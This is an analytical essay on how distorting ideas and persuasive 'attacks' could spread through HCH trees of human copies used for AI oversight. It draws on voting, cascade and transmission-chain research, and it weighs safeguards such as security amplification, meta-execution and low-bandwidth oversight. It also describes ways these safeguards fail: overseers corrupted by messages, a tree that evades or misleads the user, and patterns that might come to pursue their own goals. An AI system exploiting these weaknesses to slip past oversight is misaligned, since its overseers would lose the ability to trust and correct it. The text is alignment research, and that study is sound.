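One round of voting reduces an error rate of 1% to 0.03%, and a second reduces it to about one in four million. Voting reduces any error rate below one-half and increases any rate above one-half.

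This assumes that the parent never makes a mistake in taking the vote. John von Neumann studied the same problem in the 1950s, when he asked how to build a reliable computer from parts that sometimes fail. He noticed that three-way voting stops working if the parts fail too often, and Hajek and Weller (1991), in *On the Maximum Tolerable Noise for Reliable Computation by Formulas*, settled where the limit lies. If each vote-taker reports the opposite of the right result with chance f, the error rate after a vote is

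f + (1 − 2f)(3q² − 2q³).

If q = ½ − x, then x is the voters' edge over a coin toss, and the edge after the vote is (1 − 2f)(3x/2 − 2x³). When x is small, voting multiplies the edge by about 3/2, and the vote-taker's failures multiply it by 1 − 2f. The edge can survive many layers only if the product of these two factors is more than 1, so f must be below 1/6. With f at 10%, the error rate settles at about 15%, but with f at 1/6 or more, it approaches 50%. Hajek and Weller proved that no other way of combining three inputs at a time raises this limit.

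Evans and Schulman (2003), in *On the Maximum Tolerable Noise of k-Input Gates for Reliable Computation*, found the failure rate below which gates with any given odd number of inputs can still compute reliably. By their formula, the limit is about 23% for votes among five and about 30% for votes among nine.

These models assume that a failure is as likely to turn a wrong answer right as to turn a right answer wrong. But a copy who has fallen for a seductive idea won't recover by accident. If failures can only make things worse, the formula becomes e + (1 − e)(3q² − 2q³) and the limit drops to 1/9. Above that limit, the error rate climbs toward 100%. Both limits are far above a seeding rate of one in a million. However, asking each subquestion three times multiplies the number of leaves in a ten-level tree by 3⁹, or about 20,000.

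Voting helps, however, only where several helpers get the same question and their answers are short enough to compare. A copy who asks ten different subquestions can't take a majority of the answers, because one might be the price of a chest X-ray and another the number of people who enter prison in a year.

### When the voters make the same mistakes

The calculations also depend on voters making their mistakes independently. If each copy independently gets 1% of questions wrong, voting cuts the error rate to 0.03%. If every copy gets the same 1% of questions wrong, voting leaves the rate at 1%. On a question that nine copies in ten get wrong, voting raises the chance of a wrong answer from 90% to 97%. In the extreme case, identical copies with no random differences all give the same answer, so voting has no effect.

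In *Phase Transition for Budgeted Multi-Agent Synergy*, Liu, Kong and Pei (2026) modeled cases in between. In their model, intended mainly for language-model agents, all the voters under one parent vote as a block with probability ρ and independently otherwise. They proved that deep trees either amplify a weak signal or reduce it to chance, depending on a single number that combines the size of each group, ρ and how much of each message survives being passed on. In the three-way vote, if the voters act as a block half the time, voting multiplies a small edge by 5/4 instead of 3/2, and the failure rate that the tree can tolerate drops from 1/6 to 1/10.

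Liu and colleagues also worked out what happens when a parent averages numerical estimates instead of counting votes. If the estimates have error variance v and any two errors have correlation ρ, then the average of N estimates has error variance

v(1 + (N − 1)ρ)/N.

With a correlation of 0.3, ten helpers reduce the variance to 37% of v, which is most of the possible reduction. A million helpers reduce it to 30%, and no number of helpers can reduce it further.

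Their model makes a fresh draw at each parent to decide whether the voters there act as a block, so a mistake that gets past one vote may still fail at the next. A weakness of the copied person, however, would be present at every vote in the tree. When errors are independent, hierarchies can be good at pooling evidence. *Learning in Hierarchical Social Networks* (Zhang, Chong and colleagues, 2012) analyzes a hierarchy in which every leaf takes a measurement, every supervisor combines a group's reports into one message, and the root chooses between two hypotheses. The paper derives bounds on the root's error rate that depend on the number of leaves, but its model does not include persuasion.

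### Exposure and votes

A vote decides which answer the parent adopts, but the parent may still read the losing answer. Suppose three leaves are asked what share of people with active tuberculosis have no cough. Two reply with similar percentages, and the third sends the page about comfortable officials. The percentage wins the vote, but the parent has read the page and may repeat its argument when answering a different question or let it influence the next subquestion.

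This kind of spread depends on how many answers the parent reads. With ten subquestions and an uptake of 0.05, ab is 0.5 and the tree dampens the idea. If the parent asks each subquestion three times and reads all thirty answers, ab rises to 1.5 and the tree amplifies the idea. The repetition makes arithmetic slips much rarer, but it raises the chance that the root of a ten-level tree holds the idea from 2 in a million to about 113 in a million. The parent could avoid this by having a program tally the answers and discard the losing ones unread. That works for percentages and yes-or-no answers, but not for essays, because someone has to read them to know what they say.

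Niu, Shu and Zhao (2026), in *Reliability-Contagion Feasibility in LLM Multi-Agent Networks*, found the same tension in networks of AI agents that exchange messages in both directions. Agents need enough links to reach reliable majority decisions, but few enough to keep a false claim from multiplying. In one example, each agent's own information is right 65% of the time, and reaching 90% accuracy takes 16 links per agent. If agents accept a false claim in a third of exposures, a network in which every agent has the same number of links keeps the claim from multiplying as long as that number is below 25, so both goals are achievable. If they accept it in two-thirds of exposures, the limit falls to about 12 links and no network achieves both.

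Niu and colleagues also planted false claims among six copies of the language model grok-4.3. As the number of links per copy rose from two to five, the average number of immediate neighbors that adopted the claim rose from 0.67 to 1.67, while the proportion of exposed neighbors that adopted it stayed at one-third. The copies had received reliability scores for each source and followed them exactly in all 420 decisions. The experiment therefore confirms that a claim gains more adopters when more copies are exposed to it, but provides little evidence about how readily a model adopts a false claim without a score.

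In another version of their theory, each sender divides a fixed communication budget among its recipients, and extra links do not worsen the threshold. The equivalent in HCH would be a reader with limited attention. A copy with one day and thirty answers can't spend long on any of them. If uptake per answer falls in proportion to the number of answers, tripling the answers leaves the product of the two unchanged. How a real person's uptake would change is unknown.

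A more stubborn reader would change the result more. Suppose that a copy never repeats the idea after seeing it once, but always repeats it after seeing it in at least two of ten answers. If each answer contains the idea with a small probability q, the chance of seeing it at least twice is about 45q². When one copy in a million seeds the idea, this chance is negligible, so the idea stays at one in a million all the way up. But once the seeding rate is above about 0.6%, the idea becomes more common at each level, until almost every answer near the top of a tall enough tree contains it. Few copies would write a manifesto unprompted, but a mood or a habitual way of framing questions could easily be that common. The stubborn reader is also relying on agreement between two copies of the same person, which is weaker evidence than it seems.

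### Framings on the way down

Framings can also pass down the tree. Suppose the root frames the tuberculosis problem in terms of either cost or rights, and each copy switches to the other framing with probability s and otherwise keeps its parent's. How much does the framing at the bottom still depend on the root's choice?

*Broadcasting on Trees and the Ising Model* (Evans, Kenyon and colleagues, 2000) analyzes a bit sent down a tree where each node has b children and each link flips the bit with probability s. If b(1 − 2s)² is greater than 1, an ideal observer who sees all the leaves can guess the root's bit better than chance, however deep the tree is. If it is less than 1, that advantage shrinks toward zero as the tree gets deeper. When each copy consults ten others, a framing therefore leaves a lasting trace as long as copies switch to the opposite framing less than about 34% of the time.

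The threshold contains a square because it comes from comparing the leaves' total lean toward the root's framing with chance variation. After n handoffs, each of the bⁿ leaves leans toward that framing by (1 − 2s)ⁿ, so the total lean is bⁿ(1 − 2s)ⁿ. Chance variation in this total is at least on the order of √(bⁿ). The lean stands out from the variation if (1 − 2s)√b is greater than 1, and squaring that gives the threshold b(1 − 2s)² > 1.

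A detectable trace may be very faint in any one place. If copies switch 5% of the time, about 69% of the leaves in a ten-level tree still have the root's framing. If they switch 25% of the time, the figure is 50.1%, and an observer could learn almost nothing from a single leaf. Yet Evans and colleagues proved a bound which implies that an ideal observer of all the leaves could still identify the root's framing at least five times in six. For HCH, the share of leaves with the root's framing probably matters more than the threshold, because nobody in the tree sees all the leaves.

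The condition is looser if there are many possible framings. *Robust Reconstruction on Trees with a Growing Alphabet* (Lee, 2026) shows that as the number of possible labels grows without limit, the threshold becomes the point where the branching factor times the chance of faithful copying equals 1. Distant branches will often agree by luck when there are only two framings, but when there are thousands, two branches that use the same odd metaphor almost certainly got it from a common ancestor. In a tree with ten branches per copy, a distinctive framing can leave a lasting trace even if only slightly more than one copy in ten keeps it. This is the same condition as ab = 1 for answers on their way up, because both depend on whether unbroken chains of copying can run the length of the tree.

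Evans and colleagues also describe an older result about influence from the leaves to the root. Setting every leaf to the same value affects the root at any depth when b(1 − 2s) is greater than 1. With ten branches, this holds for any switching rate below 45%. The result is relevant to HCH because one would expect copies of one person to lean the same way.

Voting is also less reliable when three helpers receive a question in the same words, because they share its framing and may well be wrong together. Rewording the question for each helper might reduce this, if the parent can think of wordings that don't share the parent's own assumptions.

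### Chains that drift back to where they started

These broadcasting models assume that copies have no preference among framings. If the person being copied finds some framings more natural than others, each handoff can shift the idea toward those framings. Griffiths and Kalish (2007), in *Language Evolution by Iterated Learning With Bayesian Agents*, proved a theorem about the long-run effect of such preferences.

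In one model, each learner in a chain learns a language from what the previous learner says. All the learners start with the same prior, meaning the probability they give each possible language before they hear anything. Each learner hears some utterances, updates the prior by Bayes' rule, picks a language at random according to the updated probabilities, and produces utterances for the next learner. As the chain gets longer, the chance that a learner speaks a particular language converges to that language's prior probability, regardless of what the first learner heard.

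This happens because the prior is preserved, on average, from one learner to the next. If one learner's language is a random draw from the prior, its utterances follow the distribution the next learner expected before hearing any. Averaged over that distribution, the next learner's updated beliefs equal the prior. Every other starting point moves toward the prior because the original evidence enters the chain only once, while every learner applies the prior again.

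Griffiths and Kalish illustrated this with two languages that agree about half of all objects. The prior probabilities of the languages are 60% and 40%, and each learner hears a single utterance. If speakers make errors 5% of the time, the effect of the first learner's language shrinks by about 60% at every handoff. After nine handoffs, the first learner's language changes the probability that a learner adopts either language by less than a tenth of a percentage point.

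The drift is worse when learners always choose the most probable language instead of picking at random in proportion to the probabilities. In the same example, the favored language then ends up with a 95% share, although the prior gave it only 60%. The share would still be 95% even if the prior had favored that language by only 51 to 49.

The closest parallel in HCH is the long chain of copies who each read one document, improve on it and pass it on. Here moral outlooks correspond to the languages, and a few pages of notes correspond to the utterances. The theorem then suggests that a long enough chain would lose whatever the early copies discovered and return to the outlook the person began with. That would defeat the purpose of asking for the person's judgment after long reflection.

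Griffiths and Kalish's theorem assumes that nobody in the chain gets new evidence, so it doesn't apply to copies who keep checking their notes against the world. A fact that every copy remembers is part of the prior, so the chain can't lose it. Copies who write good notes forget more slowly. The theorem also fits an ordinary branching tree less closely, because learners who hear from several others at once don't end up mirroring the prior exactly. And it fails if two or more languages are perfect attractors, meaning that once someone speaks one, every later learner adopts it too. Which one the chain gets stuck in then depends on where it began.

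### When sensible people copy each other

Everyone in a group can reason well and still all reach the same wrong answer. In *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades*, Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch (1992) explained how this can happen through an information cascade, which starts when people who can see earlier choices do better to copy them than to act on their own evidence.

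Suppose several officials decide one after another whether screening prisoners is worthwhile. Before anyone looks at evidence, the odds that it is are even. Each official has a private study that is right 70% of the time, and each can see what earlier officials decided but not what their studies found. Ana goes first and follows her study. If Ben's study supports Ana's decision, he makes the same one. If it doesn't, the evidence is evenly balanced and he tosses a coin.

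Now suppose that Ana and Ben both chose screening, and that Carla's study is negative. Her study cancels out Ana's. Ben's decision is still evidence for screening, because he was more likely to choose it if his study was positive, so the odds are about 57 to 43 in favor. Carla is right to choose screening despite her own study. But she would have chosen it whatever her study found, so Dev learns nothing new from her decision. He and everyone after him are in the same position as Carla was.

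The formulas of Bikhchandani and colleagues give a 59.5% chance of a cascade toward the right answer after two officials have decided, a 19.5% chance of one toward the wrong answer, and a 21% chance of no cascade yet. In the long run, the group is wrong about a quarter of the time. A hundred officials who see only each other's decisions do barely better than one working alone, though they would almost never be wrong if they shared their studies.

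Weak HCH largely prevents this because siblings never see each other's answers. A parent who asks ten helpers the same question can pool ten judgments, each made without knowledge of the others. This protection is lost if the parent reveals earlier answers to later helpers. If the parent asks the fourth helper, "Three people have told me that screening works. Do you agree?", that helper is in Carla's position. A shared notebook would create the same problem across the entire tree, since any copy could read earlier conclusions before forming its own.

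A cascade also requires people to have different evidence, which they ignore to follow others. Copies start with the same memories, so their evidence differs mostly because their helpers have told them different things. Leaves have no helpers, so cascades are more of a danger among copies higher up, who have read different reports and might defer to each other.

Cascades are easier to break than manias in which people are truly convinced, because a cascade rests on very little evidence and everyone in it can know that. Bikhchandani and colleagues pointed out that a small amount of new public information can reverse one. Errors also become reversible if people can see each other's evidence as well as their decisions, since later people can then use the contrary findings that accumulate. If a copy sends up the verdict that screening isn't worthwhile along with the estimates behind it, the parent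 has a way to find the mistake, rather than just a decision to copy or reject.

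## Proposed safeguards and what each could stop

In the simple model, a bad idea fades when uptake times branching factor stays below 1. A safeguard can therefore help by making copies less likely to repeat the idea or by giving them less to read. It can also make the idea rarer at the start. Because the copies share their weaknesses, bringing in something from outside the tree, such as another person or an experiment, may help most. Researchers have proposed versions of all of these, mostly for other problems, and no one can test them on HCH itself.

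### Answering only what was asked

The easiest safeguard is to tell copies to answer the question and add nothing. In the tuberculosis example, the leaf would send up a percentage without the lament about comfortable officials. A program could enforce this by rejecting any reply that doesn't fit the form and putting the question to a fresh copy, so that nobody would read the rejected text.

Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, used a check of this kind on language models. Their system, MAKER, discards any reply with a formatting mistake and asks again, where most software would try to recover the content. They reasoned that a model that gets the format wrong has probably made other errors too. The same inference seems sensible for people, since a copy who answers a request for a number with an essay is probably in an unusual frame of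 mind.

A drawback is that the leaf can no longer report that the surveys are fraudulent. One compromise is to let the leaf tick a box saying that the question is misconceived, without giving reasons. The parent could then ask a fresh copy whether the surveys are sound. That copy would probably rediscover any real fraud, but it would not have seen the lament and could repeat it only by coming up with it independently.

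Forms are less useful further up the tree. The copy weighing prison screening needs a paragraph to explain how the evidence on cost is mixed, and a paragraph has room for a remark about the country's whole way of thinking about disease. At that level the safeguard is only an instruction, and the copies will break it when they think something more important is at stake. If the tree faithfully reflects this person, its answers will evade a question, or even mislead the user, wherever the person would have done so after that much thought.

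Instructions can also affect which assumptions copies pass down the tree. If a copy asks "What action is best according to these values?", the copies below it will treat a guess about the user's values as a fixed premise. If it instead asks "Given that this is my best guess about the user's values, what should I do?", they can see that the values are uncertain, and one might sensibly reply that someone should check with the user.

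### Outvoting a copy on a bad day

Dividing up work makes rare lapses more dangerous. If each of ten helpers has a 1% chance of going badly wrong, and one bad reply spoils the parent's answer, the parent's answer is bad nearly 10% of the time. After a few levels, almost every answer would be bad. *Reliability amplification* is the attempt to combine copies so that the group goes wrong less often than its members do.

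In the simplest scheme, three copies discuss a question and each propose an answer. Each then votes for every answer they find acceptable, and a random draw settles ties. If each copy lapses 1% of the time, two will rarely lapse together, so the case that matters is one bad copy against two good ones. Choosing among their answers at random would leave the error rate at exactly 1%. The scheme helps only if the two good copies can recognize a good answer more often than chance.

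They may find this hard, because a question like how to cut tuberculosis deaths has many good answers. Suppose there are 99 good plans and one terrible one, and each copy picks a plan at random. If copies with good plans can't see the merit in each other's, voting can't get the error rate below 1%. Long projects are harder still. Once the group has taken the first step of one copy's plan, the other two copies can't take over unless they understand how the plan was meant to continue. Arguing also uses up part of the one day each copy has to think.

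Voting can offset the errors added by splitting up a task only if the copies are already fairly reliable. Suppose a vote turns an error rate of r into about 3r², and splitting the task among ten helpers then multiplies the error rate by ten. Together, these steps turn r into about 30r², which is an improvement only if r is below 1 in 30.

MAKER shows how far voting can go under good conditions. Its task was the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks between three pegs and never puts a larger disk on a smaller one. Twenty disks take 1,048,575 moves, and one wrong move ruins the solution. Language models working alone go wrong within a few hundred moves. In MAKER, each call to a model chooses a single move, and the system keeps asking until one answer is ahead of every other by d votes. If a model is right with chance p and all the wrong answers agree, which is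 the worst case, the right move wins with chance

pᵈ/(pᵈ + (1 − p)ᵈ).

If a model is right 99% of the time, a lead of three votes gives it about a one in three chance of finishing the puzzle without a mistake, and a lead of four gives it about a 99% chance. Meyerson and colleagues used fairly small models and completed all the moves without an error.

The voting method works only if the right answer is more likely than any single wrong one. If 60% of copies favor the same wrong answer, requiring a four-vote lead selects that answer about 84% of the time. The puzzle also leaves no room for persuasion, since each call receives the positions of the disks and a rule for the next move.

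Reliability amplification, which uses voting among copies, reduces how often distorting ideas start but does little to stop other copies from accepting them. Voting would help with the leaf's page if the leaf wrote it on a strange day that few other copies are having. It would help much less with the copy above, who passed the argument on because it touched an uneasy conscience that all the copies have.

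### Questions too small to corrupt anyone

*Security amplification* is meant to protect against messages that would corrupt any copy who read them. Researchers call such a message an attack, even if nobody designed it to be harmful. The tree breaks questions down until no copy sees anything complicated enough to be an attack. If the simplest attack on one person is more complicated than any question the tree has to leave whole, every copy is safe, and only a more complicated attack could harm the group. Repeating the procedure with the group as the new individual should raise the required complexity again, until nobody could find an attack.

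The main technique is *meta-execution*, which relies on the pointers of strong HCH. A copy never opens a whole document. It might see only "the sentence made up of the words in [x]", where [x] points to a list, and ask other copies what the parts mean. If some phrase would unhinge anyone who read it, each of its words could go to a different copy, so nobody would have to read the whole phrase.

Arguments need similar treatment. The leaf's page moves from "poverty drives tuberculosis" and "counting cases doesn't reduce poverty" to "counting cases is an evasion". A parent could ask a copy without the context whether "measuring A is an evasion" follows from "B causes A" and "measuring A doesn't reduce B". That copy would surely say no, because there is little to find persuasive once the officials and the guilt are removed. This is the most favorable case for the technique, and it still depends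 on the parent deciding to take the argument apart before being moved by it.

The hope that questions get simpler on the way down has some mathematics behind it. Imagine asking the person to make up questions at random, by any mix of methods they like, such as typing random letters or thinking of something in their own life. Let µ(Q) be the chance that they come up with question Q. The complexity of Q is then

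k(Q) = −log µ(Q).

With base-2 logarithms, complexity is measured in bits, so a question that would come up once in a million tries has about 20 bits of complexity.

One method of making up questions matters more than the others. Half the time, say, the person thinks of a larger question and then picks at random one of the N subquestions that would arise in answering it. If Q′ is a subquestion of Q₁, Q₂ and so on, then

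µ(Q′) ≥ (µ(Q₁) + µ(Q₂) + …)/2N.

Q′ is therefore simpler than Q₁ as long as Q₁ contributes less than 1/(2N) of the sum in brackets. Roughly, someone who saw only the subquestion should have less than a 1 in 2N chance of guessing its parent question. If every question splits into 16 subquestions, 2N is 32, or 2⁵, so each subquestion must omit about five bits of information about its parent. With ten subquestions, as in the tuberculosis tree, it must omit about 4.3 bits. The cough question probably meets this condition, because it could come from a question about prisons, schools, airports or drug trials. A question about whether screening new prisoners would cut deaths over twenty years reveals much more about its parent.

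The plan also needs simple questions to be safe. The proposal's rough guesses are that, for a thoughtful person who knows about the danger in advance, 10⁸ random questions would probably contain no attack and 10³⁰ probably would. It is unclear where between those numbers attacks become likely. Someone who tries a question every thirty seconds gets through about 200,000 in a working year, so ten people would need fifty years to try 10⁸. If they concentrated on suspicious questions, they might find attacks ten to a thousand times as fast. That would cut the fifty years to five at ten times the speed, or to less than three weeks at a thousand times.

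These figures apply better to exotic attacks than to the ideas most likely to spread. Lasting attractors probably look like ordinary habits of mind, which are simple by this measure. If a copy would write the lament unprompted once in a million times, the lament's complexity is about 20 bits, well under the 27 bits that correspond to 10⁸. (The comparison is loose, because the measure is for questions and the lament is an answer.) A test on 10⁸ random messages should produce such an idea about a hundred times. But the testers would have to recognize it as a problem, and if they think like the person in the tree, they may just think it is a good point.

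An argument might also stay convincing no matter how far it is split up. It could persuade a reader, still seem sound when the reader examines the steps that persuaded them, and seem sound again when the reader examines that examination. Defenders answer that an argument this robust is convincing for reasons the person endorses, so it is unclear why we should call it an attack. That is a fair answer to a claim that screening finds few cases. It is less reassuring if the argument has changed what the person cares about, because they may endorse it only as a result of that change.

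The method's inventor conceded that a group applies selection pressure to the patterns passing through it, and that these patterns might come to pursue their own goals. The proposed remedy was to apply reliability and security amplification to groups as well as individuals, but there were no tools to analyze whether this works. The inventor later conceded that meta-execution can't work on its own, but still found the general approach plausible.

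### Seven words at a time

If only 10⁸ messages are known to be safe, perhaps a copy should read only those messages. This is *low-bandwidth oversight*, and the limit covers replies as well as questions. The copies in the tuberculosis example are high-bandwidth, since they can read anything they have time for in a day. The worry is that bigger tasks need more of these copies, and any copy who becomes corrupted can corrupt others.

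The limit allows only very short messages. A list of 10⁸ messages has room for every two-word phrase from a vocabulary of 10,000 words, and a list of 10³⁰ has room for every phrase of about seven words. The leaf's page wouldn't fit, but a slogan such as "Counting cases is how officials avoid poverty" might. A short message can't carry much of an argument, but many ideas have spread among people without one.

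Somebody could check a finite list of messages. They could write down what the person does in response to each message, then replace the person with the resulting table. At thirty seconds an entry, 10⁸ entries would take one worker about 500 years, which is a large but not absurd project. But anyone who doubts that a lookup table, consulted often enough, could plan a tuberculosis program should also doubt that low-bandwidth copies could.

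People know many things that they can use only when they see the whole problem. A fluent speaker can translate a French sentence but can't explain most of what that involves, so a tree that splits the sentence into words will translate it badly. After enough splitting, the copies may have no better option than to look the words up in a dictionary. Being helpful seems to depend on this kind of knowledge too. A good assistant notices that a request is ambiguous, guesses what the user would mind, and knows when to ask. Copies who each see two words may take the request literally and miss its other meaning. The tree could try to learn these things from people outside it, but it would face the same choice again, because long conversations might corrupt those people and short ones would leave out what they know.

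Some abilities may survive better than expected. In an informal game, two debaters argue about a picture that the judge can't see. One says that it shows a cat because it has pointed ears, then that the left ear is bounded by two lines that meet at 60 degrees, and so on down to a claim about a single pixel, which the judge may look at. In three rounds, the honest side seemed to win easily. This suggests that a tree could classify pictures without any copy ever seeing one. But whether a plan for prisons is humane can't be reduced to a detail as easy to check as a pixel.

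The limit can be even tighter for mathematics. A program can check a proof, report whether it is valid, and then discard it. The reader learns that a theorem is true without seeing any of the writer's prose, so the writer can influence the reader only by failing to prove something.

### Different people in the tree

HCH could copy a small team instead of one person, or use different people at different levels. This is the most direct answer to shared susceptibility. If the copy counting tuberculosis cases were a statistician with no strong feelings about officials, they would probably treat the leaf's page only as a missing percentage.

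The argument described earlier, which works on one person in ten, reaches the root of a ten-level tree of one person's copies nearly 9% of the time. If copies of two people take alternate levels, the argument has to work on both people, and the risk falls to about 0.9%. With three people, it is about 0.09%. These figures assume that the people's weaknesses are unrelated, so close colleagues would make a worse pair. If an argument that works on one person has an even chance of working on the other, the risk with two people is still 4.4%.

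Alternating levels may also be safer than putting a whole team at every node. A persuaded team member has all day to win over the others and can answer their objections, whereas people at different levels exchange only text.

Once other people are added to the tree, its answer no longer shows what one person would think after long reflection. If the root comes to care less about preventing deaths, it will be hard to tell whether the tree distorted the root's values or a colleague changed them in the usual way. Different people also want different things, which brings back some of the rivalry that using copies was supposed to avoid. Adding too many people is also unwise. A tree that simulated a whole research community might do well, but one that simulated the whole world would include any hostile AI systems in it, which could then send messages of their own.

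### Asking the real person

A real system would contain imitations of a person, and a poor imitation could introduce ideas that the person never had. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (2021) describes an imitator that lets the real person decide when it is unsure. It weights many models of the person by how well they fit the person's past actions, and uses only those with enough weight. It gives each possible action the lowest probability that any of these models assigns to it. These minimums usually add up to less than 1, and the remainder is the probability that the person decides instead.

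Suppose three models remain, and the choice is whether to send up the estimate of tuberculosis cases alone or with the paragraph against counting. The models put the chance of including the paragraph at 5%, 10% and 40%. The minimums are 5% for the paragraph and 60% for the plain estimate, so the imitator asks the person the remaining 35% of the time. If at least one of the three models is accurate, the imitator's chance of adding the paragraph without asking is no higher than the person's chance of adding it. The imitator also learns from each reply, so it asks less often over time.

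This protects against ideas that come from bad imitation, but not against ideas the person really would pass on. If the person would add the paragraph 40% of the time, so would a perfect imitator. Asking the real person also carries a risk, because the messages the models disagree on will tend to be the strange ones, and the person would spend the day reading an unusually odd selection of what the tree produces. If one of those messages persuaded the person, their replies would teach the imitator to repeat it.

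The number of questions could be a problem too. One sketch of a solution treats every decision as a choice between two options. It ignores models with a prior probability below t, and assumes that the dangerous models have a combined prior probability of at most m. The imitator acts if the models behind one option outweigh the rest by more than m, or if all of them agree, and otherwise asks the person. Since it asks only when the two sides are nearly balanced, each reply at first eliminates about half of the remaining weight. Once the total is down to around m, at most about m/t models are left, and each reply eliminates at least one. The person therefore has to answer roughly

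log(1/m) + m/t

questions. That is manageable if dangerous models are rare compared with the accurate one. But one critic thought there was a significant chance that m/t is 2¹⁰⁰ or more, and no one could ever answer that many.

Imitating a whole tree requires more accuracy than imitating one person. According to *Predicting HCH using expert advice*, the best predictions of a person that we should expect from an AI system don't generally yield good predictions of HCH. One likely reason is that small errors add up. If each imitation is right 99.9% of the time, a branch of 111 copies contains at least one mistake about a tenth of the time, and the full ten-level tree contains about a million mistakes.

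### Checking claims against the world

The copies in HCH can consult only their memories and each other, which may be a large part of why they are vulnerable. One proposal is to give them a laboratory and use the tree mainly for questions where they could test a good share of the subquestions.

In the simple model, if copies test claims before repeating them and catch only half of the bad ones, uptake might fall from 0.2 to 0.1, which would make a bad idea about a hundred times less likely to reach the root of the ten-level tree. Testing also avoids the main weakness of voting, because the result of a test such as an X-ray doesn't depend on what the person who ordered it wants to believe.

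Testing works better on some of the leaf's claims than on others. Copies who examined 400 people with confirmed tuberculosis could estimate the share without a cough to within about five percentage points. They could also compare countries to see whether those that count more cases do less about poverty, though the comparison would be slow and its results hard to interpret. No experiment could show that anyone who sees the evasion has a duty to report it. A framing is just as hard to test, since it determines which experiments seem worth doing.

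People also tend to avoid tests they expect to fail. When a result goes against them, they look for someone else's subquestion to blame. Even in a tree with a laboratory, selection could favor these habits, as it could favor leaving out contrary evidence.

A prominent critic of HCH was much more hopeful about a tree of the critic's own copies if they could run experiments. Without a laboratory, the copies would have to put a huge share of their effort into keeping their beliefs accurate. They would still have some hope, because a person's existing knowledge of the world contains far more evidence than any experiment has ever produced. They could also run experiments on each other.

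HCH is unusually well suited to experiments of that kind. A copy who had doubts about the leaf's page could, without opening it, attach it to one of the replies received by each of a hundred fresh copies working on unrelated questions, such as the price of an X-ray. A program could then count how many of them repeated the page's argument about comfortable officials. If most of them did, the page would be an attractor, whether or not its argument was sound, and the copy would know to check it more carefully before letting anyone else read it.

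## Experiments with people: chains, crowds and divided tasks

No one can test directly how rhetoric would spread among copies of a person, but psychologists and economists have studied for decades how ideas pass between ordinary people. In some experiments the ideas pass along a chain, where each person hears from only one other, and in others through a crowd, where each person can see what many others chose. Ought also had people divide up questions much as HCH would, though on a tiny scale.

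### Facts fade faster than alarm

Frederic Bartlett, a British psychologist, described the first transmission chains in 1932. One participant studied a story or a picture and reproduced it from memory, the next participant studied only that reproduction, and so on. Bartlett concluded that the reproductions became increasingly like what people already expected. This is hard to verify, because he hadn't established in advance what they expected, and nobody can measure exactly how far a story has moved toward an expectation.

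Later researchers chose material they could count. In *The amplification of risk in experimental diffusion chains*, Moussaïd, Brighton and Gaissmaier (2015) started 15 chains by giving the first person in each media articles on the benefits and harms of triclosan, a controversial antibacterial agent. That person discussed triclosan with a second, who discussed it with a third, and so on for up to ten people. A full chain has nine handoffs, the same number as between a leaf and the root of a ten-level tree.

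Most of the facts disappeared. In one typical chain, the first person mentioned 30 pieces of information. Only 13 reached the second position, and the three that reached the last were all distorted. People along the chain also introduced seven new pieces, two of which survived to the end. Different chains kept different facts. About half of what one chain's message contained was missing from another's at the first position, and 87% was missing by the tenth.

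Positive statements about triclosan disappeared faster than negative ones, so the messages became more one-sided as they got shorter. Speakers who thought triclosan was dangerous had a weak tendency to drop the reassuring parts. Listeners moved about 45% of the way from their own view toward the tone of what they heard. For example, someone who rated the risk at 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1 and then heard a message that was 80% negative would end up at about 0.64.

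The leaf's argument in the tuberculosis example lost its details in much the same way. In the triclosan chains, the facts changed differently from chain to chain, while the tone mostly shifted in the same direction. This also fits the suspicion that bad answers resemble each other more than good ones do. But each listener had only one source, whereas a copy in HCH usually has nine other answers to compare.

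Moussaïd and colleagues then simulated the process on a computer and found that the amplification was stronger when everyone started with the same view. A neutral message soon turned alarming if everyone in the chain was already worried. Even among neutral people, a neutral message could end up strongly positive or strongly negative, because small random changes to it shifted the next person's view, which led to further changes. Copies could amplify messages in the same way, since they all start with the same view. But the simulation assumes a rule for how people influence each other, so it illustrates the danger of shared views but doesn't test it on real people.

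### Going back to the sources

A copy who suspects that a report has become one-sided could reread the documents behind it. *Bad News Has Wings* (Jagiello and Hills, 2018) tested how well this works with 154 people in 14 chains, half about nuclear energy and half about food additives. The first person read four articles, which together gave equal space to benefits and dangers, and wrote a message to the next person. After the fifth person, each chain split into two branches. The sixth person saw only the fifth person's message in one branch, and also saw the original articles in the other.

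The articles made the sixth person's message more accurate. That person distorted 20% of the statements they passed on, compared with 61% in the other branch, and added many more new statements. But the message was not significantly less negative. On nuclear energy, people who saw the articles at the sixth position wrote more negative messages than people who had read the same articles at the first position. With only seven chains per topic, the experiment could easily have missed a modest reduction in negativity.

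The likely difference is that the sixth person read the articles alongside an alarming message. A parent in HCH can avoid this by giving the sources to a copy who hasn't seen the report. That copy is then in the position of the first person in the chain, whose messages were the most balanced.

The experiment also suggests that people take up ideas more readily on some subjects than others. Messages about nuclear energy became more negative along the chain, but the trend for food additives wasn't statistically significant. People who already knew more about the topic passed on less negativity and were less likely to change their minds. A tree might therefore be more likely to spread a bad idea when the person knows little about the subject.

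Mood also affects how people pass on information about risks. In *Acute Stress Reduces the Social Amplification of Risk Perception*, participants read six articles about triclosan and had 17 minutes to write a message about it. Stressed participants amplified the risk less. Every copy in HCH starts the day in the mood the person was in when copied, so the chance timing of the copying might make copies throughout the tree more or less likely to take up an idea.

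### Thirty-two lines of students

The triclosan chains had no correct ending, so it is hard to say exactly what they drifted toward. An experiment at the University of Louisiana at Lafayette used material simple enough to show where a chain drifts. It tested the prediction, described earlier for idealized learners, that the result of a long chain stops depending on the starting point and comes to match what the learners expected.

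In the experiment, 288 psychology students, arranged in 32 lines of nine, learned to predict the height of one bar from the width of another. Each student practiced on 50 examples with feedback and then made 50 predictions without it. Those predictions became the next student's practice examples, but none of the students knew their answers would be passed on. In some lines, the first student learned that height increased with width, and in others that it decreased. Other lines began with a U-shaped relationship or with random pairs of numbers.

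Most people expect more of one thing to mean more of another, and 28 of the 32 chains ended up with that rule, usually within a few students. Even random pairs turned into a straight-line relationship. Three chains settled on the opposite rule, that wider means shorter, and one never settled.

Nobody in this experiment was trying to persuade anyone or had anything to gain from the outcome. The students were strangers, but they shared an expectation because almost everyone has it. Copies would also share the expectations that make a person unusual, such as a distrust of officials, so a chain of copies could drift toward conclusions that a chain of strangers would not reach.

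The students could check their beliefs only against the previous student's answers, whereas copies also remember a great deal about the world. The three exceptional lines also suggest that a chain can settle in more than one way, and that chance may decide which.

### Cascades that keep breaking

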